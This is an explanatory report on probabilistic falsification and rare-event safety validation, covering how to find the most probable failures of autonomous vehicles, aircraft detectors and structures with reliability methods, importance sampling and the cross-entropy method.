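# Probabilistic falsification: searching for the most probable failures under a generative model

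## What it means to search for the most probable failure

Probabilistic falsification is a method for testing systems whose mistakes can kill people, such as self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance. The tester runs the system in a simulator, looks for conditions under which it fails, and ranks those conditions by how probable they are in real use. The ranking requires a probability model of the system's environment, including factors such as sensor noise, wind and the behavior of other drivers. Plain falsification accepts any failure, so it doesn't need this model.

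*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the many algorithms in use with one set of definitions. A textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press), is due about 10 November 2026. Three of its four authors also worked on the survey. One of them, Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford, also co-wrote much of the experimental work, so the definitions and a good part of the evidence come from the same group of people.

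### Why probability comes in

An oncoming driver can nearly always hit your car by swerving across the centre line at the last moment, and no driving software, however good, will get out of the way in time. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this case to explain why it searches for likely failures and not just any failure. Every car on the road can fail, so confirming that one can gives an engineer nothing to repair. A search might instead find a crash in which the car ahead brakes fairly hard while the radar misjudges the distance to it by a metre. Hard braking and small radar errors happen all the time, so that crash is worth investigating closely.

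In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) propose measuring how often dangerous scenarios arise in ordinary traffic, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict on each scenario. They argue that keeping the yes-or-no question and excluding crashes for which the software bears no blame quickly becomes unmanageable. For example, a self-driving car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up from behind. Whether it behaved correctly depends on who else was near the junction and whether the rules allow for runaway trucks. Every rule needs exceptions, and people will disagree about them.

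The system under test is the one whose failures the tester is looking for, here the car's software. A disturbance, written x, consists of the random quantities that the tester may set, such as the oncoming driver's steering and the errors in the car's own sensors. It is usually a sequence over time, so a scenario with 100 time steps and two random quantities per step makes x a list of 200 numbers. The generative model p(x) is a probability distribution over such lists, with a high density for moderate braking and a very low one for a last-second swerve. The failure set contains all the disturbances that make the system violate its stated requirement.

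The tester usually treats the system as a black box, choosing x, running the simulator and observing the result. Formal verification instead reasons about the system's internals and can prove that no failure exists. Corso and colleagues note that formal verification has difficulty scaling to large problems, including neural networks with millions of parameters. Black-box testing scales much better, but finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have missed one.

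### Robustness

A search needs a way to tell runs that nearly failed from runs that were never close to failing. Robustness, written r(x), measures how far a run was from failing, with zero or below meaning failure. For a car, it can be the smallest gap to any other vehicle during the run. Corso and colleagues give a more complicated requirement for aircraft, that two planes must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. At each instant, we subtract 500 from the horizontal distance and 100 from the vertical distance, and keep the larger result. The robustness is the smallest value kept over the whole flight. Planes that pass 800 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically have a robustness of 300. If they pass 450 feet apart horizontally instead, the robustness is −40, which is a failure.

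The score is cruder than it looks because the horizontal term tends to decide the result. Horizontal distances in the air run to thousands of feet, while vertical ones are often far smaller. Corso and colleagues warn that a variable of large magnitude can dominate the others in this way, and that kinks in the function can make it awkward to minimise.

### Three tasks and one distribution

Corso and colleagues divide the work into three tasks. In the formulas below, 1{...} equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise.

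| Task | Formula | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | find any x with r(x) ≤ 0 | discovering unknown ways to fail |
| Most likely failure | maximise p(x) over all x with r(x) ≤ 0 | deciding what to fix first |
| Failure probability | P = ∫ 1{r(x) ≤ 0} p(x) dx | acceptance and certification |

Falsification does not use p(x). Searching for the most likely failure uses p(x) to compare failures, and estimating the failure probability P requires integrating p(x) over the entire failure set. Some methods address all three tasks, such as the algorithm Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) present in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*.

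Behind the three tasks stands one object, the failure distribution:

f(x) = 1{r(x) ≤ 0} · p(x) / P

The failure distribution is the generative model with every harmless disturbance removed and the remainder rescaled to sum to one. It describes how likely each failure is, given that one occurs. Any sample from it solves the falsification task, its highest point is the most likely failure, and the constant in its denominator is the failure probability. It also shows how many different kinds of failure there are and how common each is relative to the rest, which none of those three answers gives on its own. This is why Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, set out to sample from the failure distribution of a commercial truck's driving software.

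### An example with numbers

In a simple case, the disturbance is a single number x drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails whenever x is 4 or more, so its robustness is r(x) = 4 − x.

A falsifier that minimises robustness on the range from −10 to 10 returns 10, where the robustness is −6. This failure is genuine but useless, because a ten-standard-deviation disturbance will practically never occur. The most likely failure is 4, on the edge of the failure set, where the density is about 1.7 × 10^18 times the density at 10. The failure probability is the area under the bell curve beyond 4, about 3.2 in 100,000.

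The failure distribution is the part of the curve to the right of 4, scaled up. It falls steeply, with the average failure at about 4.23, about 89 percent of failures below 4.5, and 99 percent below 5. The most likely failure in this example is therefore representative of nearly all the others. But a system that can fail in several unrelated ways has several such regions, and the most likely failure in one region can't be used to infer what failures in the others look like.

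Ranking failures by probability also ignores their severity. If failures further past the threshold did more damage, the falsifier's answer of 10 would be the worst case, but a ranking by p(x) would put it last. A tester who cares mainly about fatal crashes has to write severity into the requirement, or the search will return mostly minor collisions.

### Putting likelihood into the search

Corso and colleagues describe two ways to make an optimiser look for likely failures. The first brings in likelihood as a second goal, once the search has found a failure. The optimiser minimises

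J(x) = r(x) if r(x) > 0, and J(x) = −p(x) if r(x) ≤ 0.

The objective depends only on robustness outside the failure set and only on probability density inside it. Every failure scores below every non-failure, and among failures the one with the highest density scores lowest, so in the example the minimum lies exactly at 4. An optimiser that starts deep in the failure set will have trouble reaching it, because the objective there is flat to many decimal places. At x = 10 the density is about 8 × 10⁻²³, and it stays tiny for a long way toward 4.

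The other way is a weighted penalty for unlikely disturbances:

J(x) = r(x) − λ p(x),

where the tester picks the weight λ. Corso and colleagues suggest that this may be easier to optimise. It is also easy to get wrong, as the one-dimensional example shows. For any λ below about 25 the minimum sits at 10, because the reward for failing more deeply outweighs a density that is practically zero out there anyway. Above 25 the minimum jumps to a point near 0, a very probable disturbance that causes no failure. No weight produces 4.

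Replacing p(x) with its logarithm helps a good deal. For weights λ of 0.1 or more, the minimum then lies at 1/λ, so it moves smoothly from 10 toward 0 as λ grows, and a weight of one quarter gives the right answer, 4. But a tester would have to know the answer already to choose that weight. In practice, testers try several weights or add a rule that stops rewarding deeper failure once the system has failed. Logarithms also help with long scenarios. When the disturbances at successive time steps are independent, the density of the sequence is a product of many small numbers, and its logarithm is a sum that a search can build up step by step. Adaptive stress testing works with such sums. It uses reinforcement learning to look for failures and, according to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), to maximise their probability.

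### The cost of waiting for failures

The failure probability has an obvious estimator. Draw N disturbances from p(x), run the simulator on each, and divide the number of failures by N. This is Monte Carlo sampling, and its error is easy to derive. Each run gives a 1 with probability P and a 0 otherwise, so a single outcome has variance P(1 − P). The average of N independent runs has variance P(1 − P)/N. Take the square root to get the standard error, then divide by P to express it as a fraction of the quantity of interest:

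relative error = √( (1 − P) / (PN) )

For a relative error of 10 percent, N must be 100(1 − P)/P. In the example, that is about 3.2 million runs, of which about 100 will be failures. At ten seconds a run, one computer would need a year. PyApprox's *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a tutorial for a software library, gives the rule of thumb as 100/P, or 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million failure. For a given relative error, N depends only on P, so Monte Carlo sampling has the advantage of needing no more runs when x is ten thousand numbers than when it is one.

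Fewer runs will usually show no failures. For the example system, 2,000 runs have a 94 percent chance of showing none. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 Monte Carlo simulations of their truck's software and saw no collisions. At 95 percent confidence, that result rules out only failure probabilities above about 1 in 670, which isn't enough on its own to justify putting a truck on the highway.

Failures are even rarer when they require two unlikely conditions at once. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) studies this case. If the conditions have probabilities δ and ε, observing one failure takes about 1/(δε) samples, or a million when each probability is one in a thousand. A more accurate generative model doesn't reduce this number, because the failures are also that rare in reality.

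### Sampling from the wrong distribution on purpose

Importance sampling gets around the wait. The tester draws disturbances from a proposal distribution q(x), under which failures are more common, and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts with a weight, p(x) divided by q(x):

estimate of P = (1/N) · Σ 1{r(xᵢ) ≤ 0} · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that gives some density to every possible failure, but its scatter depends on the proposal. In the example, if q is a bell curve of the same width centred at 4, half the draws are failures. A failure at 4 gets a weight of about 1 in 3,000, and one at 5, which is much less plausible under p(x), gets about 1 in 160,000. With this proposal, a 10 percent error takes about 450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for Monte Carlo sampling.

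The best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every weight then equals P exactly, and a single run gives the answer with no error. Nobody can use it directly, because writing it down requires P. Practical methods try to get close to it, and many of them measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(f ‖ q) = the average, over x drawn from f, of log( f(x)/q(x) )

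The divergence is zero when q equals f and grows as q assigns too little density where f is high. It is infinite if q is zero on part of the failure set. In the example, the divergence is 10.4 for p(x) and about 1.5 for the bell curve centred at 4. O'Kelly and colleagues choose their proposal with the cross-entropy method, which reduces this divergence in rounds.

A bad proposal can mislead without any visible sign. If the system in the example also failed at −4 or below, the true failure probability would double to about 6.3 in 100,000. The proposal centred at 4 would practically never produce a draw below −4, so a tester with 450 runs would report about 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, with an apparent error of only 10 percent. The estimate would still be right on average, but only because of draws too rare to expect in practice. A search can go wrong in the same way by returning variants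 of one failure and missing the other kinds, which is called mode collapse.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends drawing some runs from the proposal and the rest from the ordinary operating distribution as a precaution. If half the runs come from each, no weight can exceed 2, whereas the proposal centred at 4 would on its own give a failure at −4 a weight of about 26 billion. The estimate can still be unreliable when there are few runs. The mixture finds the failures at −4 no faster than plain Monte Carlo, which would hardly ever find one in 450 runs, and a single such failure would push the estimate to about 0.0045, some 70 times the true value.

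### Where the generative model comes from

Everything so far has taken p(x) as given. Corso and colleagues say it can come from expert knowledge or data. An expert might state that a sensor's errors are roughly normal with a certain spread. Warner and colleagues do something similar, but they take the spread from a requirement. Real sensor noise is skewed, costly to measure and specific to each set of hardware, so they wrote down the largest errors that an acceptable sensor may make and used those as p(x). The failures they find are therefore relative to this specification, and the probabilities are not estimates for any truck on the road.

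O'Kelly and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in recorded highway traffic and used them to drive the surrounding cars in the simulator. Such a model can represent habits that no expert would think to write down, but it is least reliable for behaviour that the recordings rarely contain, such as dangerous driving. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the failure probability is meaningful only insofar as one can estimate the underlying distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. DNV attaches the same condition to its certificates and adds that the simulator must resemble the real system.

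How much an error in p(x) matters depends on the task. Suppose the true standard deviation in the one-sided example is 1.1, but the tester has assumed 1. The failure probability is then about 14 in 100,000, more than four times the tester's figure, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. The most likely failure is still 4. When the model has the right shape but the wrong scale, the ranking of failures can stay correct even if the estimate of how often they happen is badly wrong.

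Errors of shape are worse because they can also change the ranking. Lee and colleagues, for instance, assume that disturbances at different time steps are independent. Under that assumption, if a sensor reads one standard deviation too high for 50 steps in a row, the density of that sequence of errors is about 70 billion times lower than that of a sequence with no error. But if the real sensor drifts slowly, with each reading's error carrying over almost entirely to the next, a constant offset of this size is common. A search that uses the independent model will still rank the resulting crash near the bottom.

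## Structures and runway detectors: locating the single most probable failure

Civil engineers were calculating the most probable failure of a beam long before anyone tested driving software this way. Their field, structural reliability, emerged in the mid-1970s and typically deals with failure probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million, according to a reliability software manual (Marelli, Schöbi and Sudret, 2023).

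Suppose a beam's strength and load are independent and normally distributed, with means of 200 and 100 and a standard deviation of 20 each. The beam fails when the load reaches the strength. An older way to score such a design was to divide the average safety margin by its standard deviation. If the margin is strength minus load, the score is 3.54. If the margin is the logarithm of strength over load, which is zero in exactly the same cases, the usual linearised calculation gives 3.10. These scores correspond to failure probabilities of 2.0 and 9.7 in 10,000 for the same beam. Song's lecture notes at Seoul National University work through a similar contradiction.

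Abraham Hasofer and Niels Lind solved this problem in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974) by measuring the distance from the average case to the edge of the failure set, which does not depend on how the margin's formula is written. For the beam, let u₁ be the strength's deviation from its mean, in standard deviations, and u₂ the load's. This puts the average case at the origin, and the beam fails on and beyond the line u₂ − u₁ = 5. The point on that line nearest the origin is (−2.5, 2.5), where strength and load are both 150. Engineers call this the design point, and its distance from the origin, here 3.54, the reliability index β.

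The 1974 index used only means and covariances. Lind (1977) extended it to full probability distributions by transforming every uncertain quantity into an independent standard normal. For a single quantity with cumulative distribution F, the transformation is u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. If the annual maximum wind speed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding some value, that value becomes u = 3.09, whatever the shape of the original distribution.

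The nearest failure is also the most probable one in these coordinates, because the density of n independent standard normals depends only on distance from the origin:

p(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−|u|²/2)

The design point is therefore the most likely failure when p is expressed in the new coordinates. The first-order reliability method replaces the true failure boundary with a flat one tangent to it at the design point, which gives the estimate P ≈ Φ(−β) for the failure probability, the normal tail beyond β.

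### Finding the point

The standard search needs the robustness g(u) and its gradient ∇g(u), the rate at which robustness changes with each variable. It goes like this:

1. Start at the origin, u = 0.
2. Run the model to get g(u) and ∇g(u).
3. Pretend that g is linear, which makes the failure boundary a flat plane.
4. Move to the point on that plane nearest the origin: u_new = [(∇g(u)·u − g(u)) / |∇g(u)|²] ∇g(u).
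5. Repeat from step 2 until u stops moving. Its length is β.

For the beam, g is 100 + 20u₁ − 20u₂ and the gradient is (20, −20), so the first step lands on (−2.5, 2.5) and the search ends. Chiron (2023), in a doctoral thesis on high-dimensional reliability, says the search takes under a hundred model runs when the gradient is available, even for very small probabilities. Without a gradient, the tester has to estimate it by changing each variable slightly in turn, which takes about 101 runs per step for 100 variables.

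The estimate Φ(−β) is exact when the boundary is flat, in any number of dimensions. Curvature introduces an error, and a second-order version corrects for it:

P ≈ Φ(−β) · ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2)

Here the κᵢ are the curvatures of the boundary at the design point, negative where it bends around the origin.

A test case in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) shows how much this matters. It has 100 standard normal variables and a failure boundary at distance 4 along one direction, with an adjustable bend in another. With a mild bend (κ = −0.2), the exact failure probability is 6.4 in 100,000. The first-order estimate is 3.2 in 100,000, half the exact value, and the second-order estimate is 7.1 in 100,000.

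When the boundary bends three times as much, the search finds the wrong point. Starting from the origin, it jumps to the point at distance 4 and stays there, because the gradient at that point leads straight back to it. Two other points on the boundary are closer, at distance 3.25. The search therefore reports a failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000, when the true value is 141 in 100,000. Starting slightly to one side makes it converge on one of the nearer points, but a tester who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to try this.

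*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) presents further difficult cases, all in two dimensions. One boundary is a wavy circle with seven equally near design points, of which the first-order method counts only one. Another is a wavy line, and the method wrongly counts the gaps between its crests as failures. In the "metaball" case, the nearest failure is at distance 4.26, but a hill of high robustness lies in the way, so gradient searches end at a different point at distance 5.26.

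| Case | First-order estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wavy circle | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.58 × 10⁻³ |
| Wavy line | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Metaball, nearest point | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Metaball, point the search finds | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The answer in the last row is about 150 times too low, and nothing in the output indicates the error. Chiron calls the lack of any error measure the major weakness of these methods. A partial remedy, which Chiron credits to Der Kiureghian and Dakessian, is to search for more design points. After finding one, the tester adds an artificial bump to the robustness around it, so that the neighbourhood counts as safe, and restarts the search from the opposite side of the origin. The procedure ends when the search returns a point that exists only because of a bump.

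The method can still work well on the problems it was developed for. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985) compared the index with exact solutions in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index* and found it extremely accurate, though Hasofer had helped develop it. However, even a correctly located design point may give little information about the other failures.

### A high peak with almost nothing under it

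Suppose a system takes one standard normal disturbance and fails in two places: between 3.0 and 3.0001, and anywhere below −3.5. The most likely failure is at 3.0, where the density is about five times the density at −3.5. But the region around it is so narrow that it holds only about 0.2 percent of the failure probability, so an engineer who repairs only that failure leaves almost all of the failure probability in place. The first-order estimate of the failure probability is also too high, at 1.35 in 1,000 when the true value is 0.23 in 1,000.

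The usual defence comes from large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how fast rare events become rarer. Shrink all the noise by a factor s, so that each disturbance has standard deviation s instead of 1. As s goes to zero, the failure probability behaves like

P ≈ C(s) · exp(−β²/(2s²))

where C(s) changes much more slowly than the exponential. The nearest failure therefore sets the leading exponent, and anything farther away eventually becomes negligible by comparison. For normal disturbances this is the reliability engineers' own theory in different notation. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026), a paper on power grids, shows that its first-order large-deviations formula coincides with the first-order reliability method.

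The argument is correct, and it applies to the two-region system too. With half the noise, the thin region holds 49 percent of the failure probability, and with a third of the noise, it holds 99.99 percent. But at half the noise, where the two regions are nearly equal, the total failure probability has already dropped from 2.3 in 10,000 to about 2.5 in a trillion. A tester can't use a theorem about the limit to determine whether a system that fails once in 4,000 runs is close to that limit.

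Leaving out the factor C(s) can also cause a large error. Even for a flat boundary at distance 4, the exponential alone gives a failure probability of 34 in 100,000, which is about ten times too high. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) calls the factor essential for a sharp estimate and gives a formula for it that is equivalent to the second-order reliability method.

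I think a better and more practical reply is that real failure regions are seldom very narrow. If hard braking at one strength causes a crash, slightly harder braking usually does too. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes that when there are few variables, the neighbourhood of the design point often contributes a significant share of the failure probability. A tester can check this by running only a few dozen disturbances around the point and counting how many fail.

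Even in a broad region, the design point is an atypical failure because it lies on the edge, where the system has only just failed. *Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) proposes also reporting a "Mean Failure Point", a representative point whose robustness equals the average among failures. For a flat boundary at distance 4, this point lies in the same direction as the design point, at distance 4.23. With curved boundaries or several kinds of failure, it can lie in a very different direction. The paper also defines a "buffered" index that falls when failures tend to be severe, which lets an engineer distinguish two structures that fail equally often but with different severity.

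### A hundred dimensions

With many variables, the design point looks nothing like a typical failure. Suppose a system has 100 independent standard normal variables and fails when the first is at least 4. The design point has a first value of 4 and zeros elsewhere, so its distance from the origin is 4. A typical failure has a first value a little above 4 and ordinary random values elsewhere, which puts it about 10.8 from the origin. The density is roughly 10²² times higher at the design point than at a typical failure, yet the chance that a given failure lies within 5 of the origin is less than 1 in 10³³.

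In 100 dimensions, there is very little volume near the origin, so samples almost never land there even though the density is highest. About 95 percent of all draws, including harmless ones, have lengths between 8.6 and 11.4. If the 100 numbers are sensor errors over 100 time steps, the design point describes a run in which the sensor is perfect except for one very large error.

That may be what an engineer wants to see. The 99 zeros mean that the other readings play no part in the failure, and the first-order estimate is exact here because the boundary is flat. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (2018) shows more generally that failures concentrate along the direction of the design point as the event becomes rarer. In the perpendicular directions they keep their ordinary spread, which changes the probability only by a factor that varies more slowly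 than the exponential.

A slow factor can still be large when 99 directions each contribute to it. Suppose the safe region is a ball of radius 20 in 100 dimensions, placed so that its surface comes within 4 of the origin at one point. The surface's curvature is only 0.05, so it would look nearly flat in a two-dimensional plot. The first-order estimate of the failure probability is again 3.2 in 100,000, but the true value is about 11 percent. Ordinary noise in the other 99 directions usually carries the system most of the way to the surface, so only a modest deviation toward the nearest point is needed to cause failure. The second-order formula multiplies 99 small corrections into a factor of about 63,000, which raises the estimate to about 2, an impossible value for a probability.

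In this example, over 99.9 percent of the failures lie on the side of the flat approximation that the first-order method treats as safe. This cannot happen if the whole failure set lies beyond the plane that touches it at the design point, a condition stated in *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (2020). Checking this condition in 100 dimensions is much harder than finding the design point.

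Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, used a geometric argument to challenge the design point's significance for strongly nonlinear problems. As Chiron summarises it, the failures that matter are in the thin shell where nearly all samples fall, and design points typically lie well inside the region it encloses. An approximation that is accurate around the design point can be badly wrong in the shell.

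The design point can still help with sampling. Au and Beck (2003), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, found that proposals centred on design points remain usable with many variables, provided that their spread stays close to that of the original distribution. In the flat example, a proposal centred on the design point with the correct spread in every direction needs about 450 runs for a 10 percent error, the same as in one dimension. If the spread is 20 percent too wide in the 99 irrelevant directions, it needs about 70,000. Katafygiotis and Zuev, however, conclude that choosing a suitable fixed proposal for general high-dimensional nonlinear problems is practically impossible.

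### The peak depends on the scale

A tester can also change which failure is most likely by recording a variable on a different scale, without changing the system. Suppose a camera-based detector fails when the scene is at least 20 times brighter than usual, or when it has less than about 3 percent of its usual brightness, and that the natural logarithm of relative brightness follows a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale these limits are about 3 and −3.5, and the glare failure has about five times the density of the darkness failure. If brightness is recorded as a plain ratio instead, the darkness failure has about 130 times the density of the glare failure.

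Both answers are valid. A density is probability per unit of the scale, so the logarithm changes the densities by stretching the dark end and compressing the bright end. The probabilities are the same on either scale, 1.35 in 1,000 for glare and 0.23 in 1,000 for darkness. A linear change of scale, such as feet to metres, multiplies every density by the same number, so only a non-linear change can alter the ranking.

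Structural engineers avoid the ambiguity by always looking for the peak in standard normal coordinates. This convention is enough when the variables are independent, but dependent variables can be transformed in more than one way. The Rosenblatt transformation, for example, handles the variables one at a time, each conditional on those before it, and a different order can give a different design point. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) reports almost no applications of the Rosenblatt transformation and describes the Nataf transformation as more practical.

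Large deviations also help here, because the stretching factor stays fixed while the exponential gap between the two failures grows as the noise shrinks. In the camera example, the two failures have equal density on the plain scale when the noise is halved. With any less noise, glare is the more likely failure on both scales. At the original noise level, which failure is more likely depends on the scale, so a tester who reports "the most likely failure" should say which scale they used.

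### A neural network that looks for runways

Two of these three difficulties are manageable when the disturbance has only a couple of dimensions, because the tester can map the whole set of failures, not just the most probable one. Moss and colleagues did this for a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's forward camera. The aircraft company Xwing funded the work, and two of its staff are co-authors. The paper reports that the method was being used to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

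The test conditions are the approach angle, between 1 and 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles. Under the generative model, the angle is normally distributed with mean 3 degrees and standard deviation 0.5 degrees, and short distances, where detection matters most, are more likely. For each angle and distance, a flight simulator renders the view from the cockpit, and the network either detects the runway or misses it.

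A yes-or-no result rules out the search for the design point described above, because it has no gradient. So Moss and colleagues fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts what the detector would do at points they haven't tested. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which interpolates between past results and attaches an uncertainty σ(x) to every prediction. A logistic function turns its output into a failure chance h(x) between 0 and 1. Each round of their method, Bayesian safety validation, chooses three new tests:

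- **Exploration:** the point that maximises σ(x) · p(x)^(1/(αt)), where the surrogate is unsure and the conditions are plausible.
- **Boundary refinement:** the point that maximises [h(x)(1 − h(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · p(x)^(1/(αt)). The product h(1 − h) is largest at h = 0.5, on the predicted edge of the failure set.
- **Failure sampling:** a random draw from p(x), limited to the region where the surrogate, with some allowance for uncertainty, predicts failure.

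Here t is the round number and α is a constant. The exponent shrinks as t grows, so the search starts with probable conditions and gradually moves toward weighting all conditions equally. The three results from each round update the surrogate before the next round begins.

At the end, the most likely failure is the failed test with the highest p(x), so it is always a real failure of the detector, not a surrogate prediction. Moss and colleagues use the surrogate to estimate the failure probability. They lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two conditions, add up p(x) at the points where h(x) is at least 0.5, and divide by the sum of p(x) over the whole grid.

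An experiment on a toy problem with two square failure regions shows that a method's estimate of the failure probability and the most likely failure it finds need different tests. With 90 runs, exploration alone estimated the failure probability to within 4.4 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for all three rules together. But the most likely failure it found had less than an eighth the density of the one that all three rules found together. Boundary refinement alone misestimated the probability by 94 percent because it kept refining one failure region and neglected the other.

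The runway detector was tested 999 times over 333 rounds, and it failed 571 of those tests. The count is high because the method concentrates its tests where failures are likely. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, so plain Monte Carlo sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of tests. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests. The surrogate also showed several separate failure regions, which a search for a single design point would have reduced to one.

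The most likely failure had a density of 0.02. The highest density anywhere in the model is about 0.64, so these conditions are only about 30 times less probable than a normal approach close to the runway. Which failure is most likely also depends on the scale used for distance. If the tester had recorded the logarithm of the distance, every density would be multiplied by the distance, and a miss farther out could become the most likely failure.

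Moss and colleagues could not check their estimate for the detector because they did not know its true failure probability. On three toy problems with known failure probabilities, the method's estimates came within 1 percent after 999 runs. The method would still miss the sliver from the earlier example, because if no test lands in a failure region, the surrogate may mark the region as safe and the estimate then leaves it out. Moss and colleagues also stress that the density and the failure probability depend largely on the assumed distributions of angle and distance, and they suggest learning these from recorded flights.

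Adding roll angle, time of day and weather, as they suggest, would expand the same grid to about 31 trillion points across all five conditions. For problems of that size, they recommend going back to sampling, with a proposal distribution that adapts as results come in.

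## Simulated highway traffic: the cross-entropy method

A proposal distribution that adapts as results come in needs a rule for adapting, and the cross-entropy method is the best-known one. Reuven Rubinstein developed it from a 1997 algorithm for estimating the probability of rare events in networks, and soon found that it also worked as a general-purpose optimiser. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, which Rubinstein co-wrote, set out the procedure. In this report's notation it runs as follows:

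1. Choose a family of proposals q_θ(x), such as all bell curves of width 1, where θ stands for the numbers that pick out one member (here the mean). Start with the member that matches the generative model p(x).
2. Draw N disturbances from the current proposal q(x) and run the simulator on each.
3. Keep the most dangerous fraction ρ of the runs, usually the worst 1 to 10 percent. The highest robustness among them is this round's level, ℓ. If ℓ is below zero, set it to zero and keep every failure.
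4. Refit the proposal by choosing the θ that maximises Σ wᵢ log q_θ(xᵢ) over the kept runs, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).
5. Go back to step 2 with the new proposal. Once the level has reached zero, draw a final batch and estimate the failure probability by importance sampling.

Because of the levels, the search can work even if the first round produces no failures. It learns from the runs that came closest to failing, and the next proposal produces runs that come closer.

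The refit in step 4 comes from trying to bring the proposal as close as possible to the failure distribution f(x), as measured by the KL divergence:

D(f ‖ q_θ) = ∫ f(x) log f(x) dx − ∫ f(x) log q_θ(x) dx

Only the second integral depends on θ, so minimising the divergence means making that integral as large as possible. Now substitute f(x) = 1{r(x) ≤ 0} p(x)/P and drop the constant P. The task becomes

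maximise ∫ 1{r(x) ≤ 0} p(x) log q_θ(x) dx.

This is an average over draws from p(x), which almost never fail. Importance sampling turns it into a weighted average over draws from the current proposal q(x). Step 4 replaces that average with a sum over the actual runs, and the failure threshold of zero with the level ℓ. The result is maximum-likelihood fitting with weighted data points.

For bell curves of width 1, log q_θ(x) is −(x − θ)²/2 plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

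new mean = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

a weighted average of the dangerous runs. De Boer and colleagues note that the same formula covers every natural exponential family, a large class of distributions that includes the exponential.

### With and without the weights

Take the earlier example of a standard normal disturbance and a system that fails at 4 or above, and keep the top tenth of runs in each round. With very many runs per round, the proposal's mean moves like this:

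| Round | Level, with weights | Mean, with weights | Level, no weights | Mean, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.04 | 3.32 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.26 |

The weighted search stops at 4.23, the average failure under p(x). A proposal centred there needs about 450 runs for a 10 percent error. The unweighted search reaches 7.02 in the next round and keeps going, even though the density at 7.02 is already about 17 million times lower than at 4. Holding its level at 4 slows the search but doesn't stop it.

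De Boer and colleagues drop the weights when they use the method for optimisation, because the starting distribution is then arbitrary and the results need no correcting back to it. A tester who wants any failure at all can drop them for the same reason. *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method* (Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos, 2012) uses the method to falsify hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, as a thermostat does. The search was guided by robustness and found violations faster and more consistently than the other optimisers in the testing tool S-TaLiRo. *Cross entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012) applies cross-entropy to estimating the probability of a rare violation, which requires the weights.

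The choice of family matters as well. If the unweighted search also refits the width, the bell curve shrinks to 41 percent of its previous width each round, and its mean stalls at 2.98 without ever reaching a failure. De Boer and colleagues guard against similar premature freezing by mixing each new set of parameters with the old one. If the weighted search refits the width, the closest bell curve to the failure distribution, as measured by KL divergence, has a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of only 0.22. It is still unusable as a proposal, because it so rarely produces a failure above 5 that the weights there become enormous and the variance of the final estimate is infinite.

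When the family of distributions suits the problem, the cross-entropy method can need far fewer runs than Monte Carlo sampling. De Boer and colleagues estimated the chance that the shortest route through a small network with five links of random length exceeds a limit. Five rounds of 1,000 runs and a final batch of 100,000 gave an estimate of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3 percent. Monte Carlo sampling needed 100 million runs for the same precision.

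### Drivers learned from a Californian motorway

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to about 500 random quantities, up from five. Their 2018 experiment is now dated, and its driving networks were simple even by 2019 standards, but it clearly shows how the method behaves at that size.

The experiments tested two driving networks on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with five other cars. One network drove using lidar, a laser range scanner. The other steered from rendered camera images and used lidar only for the throttle.

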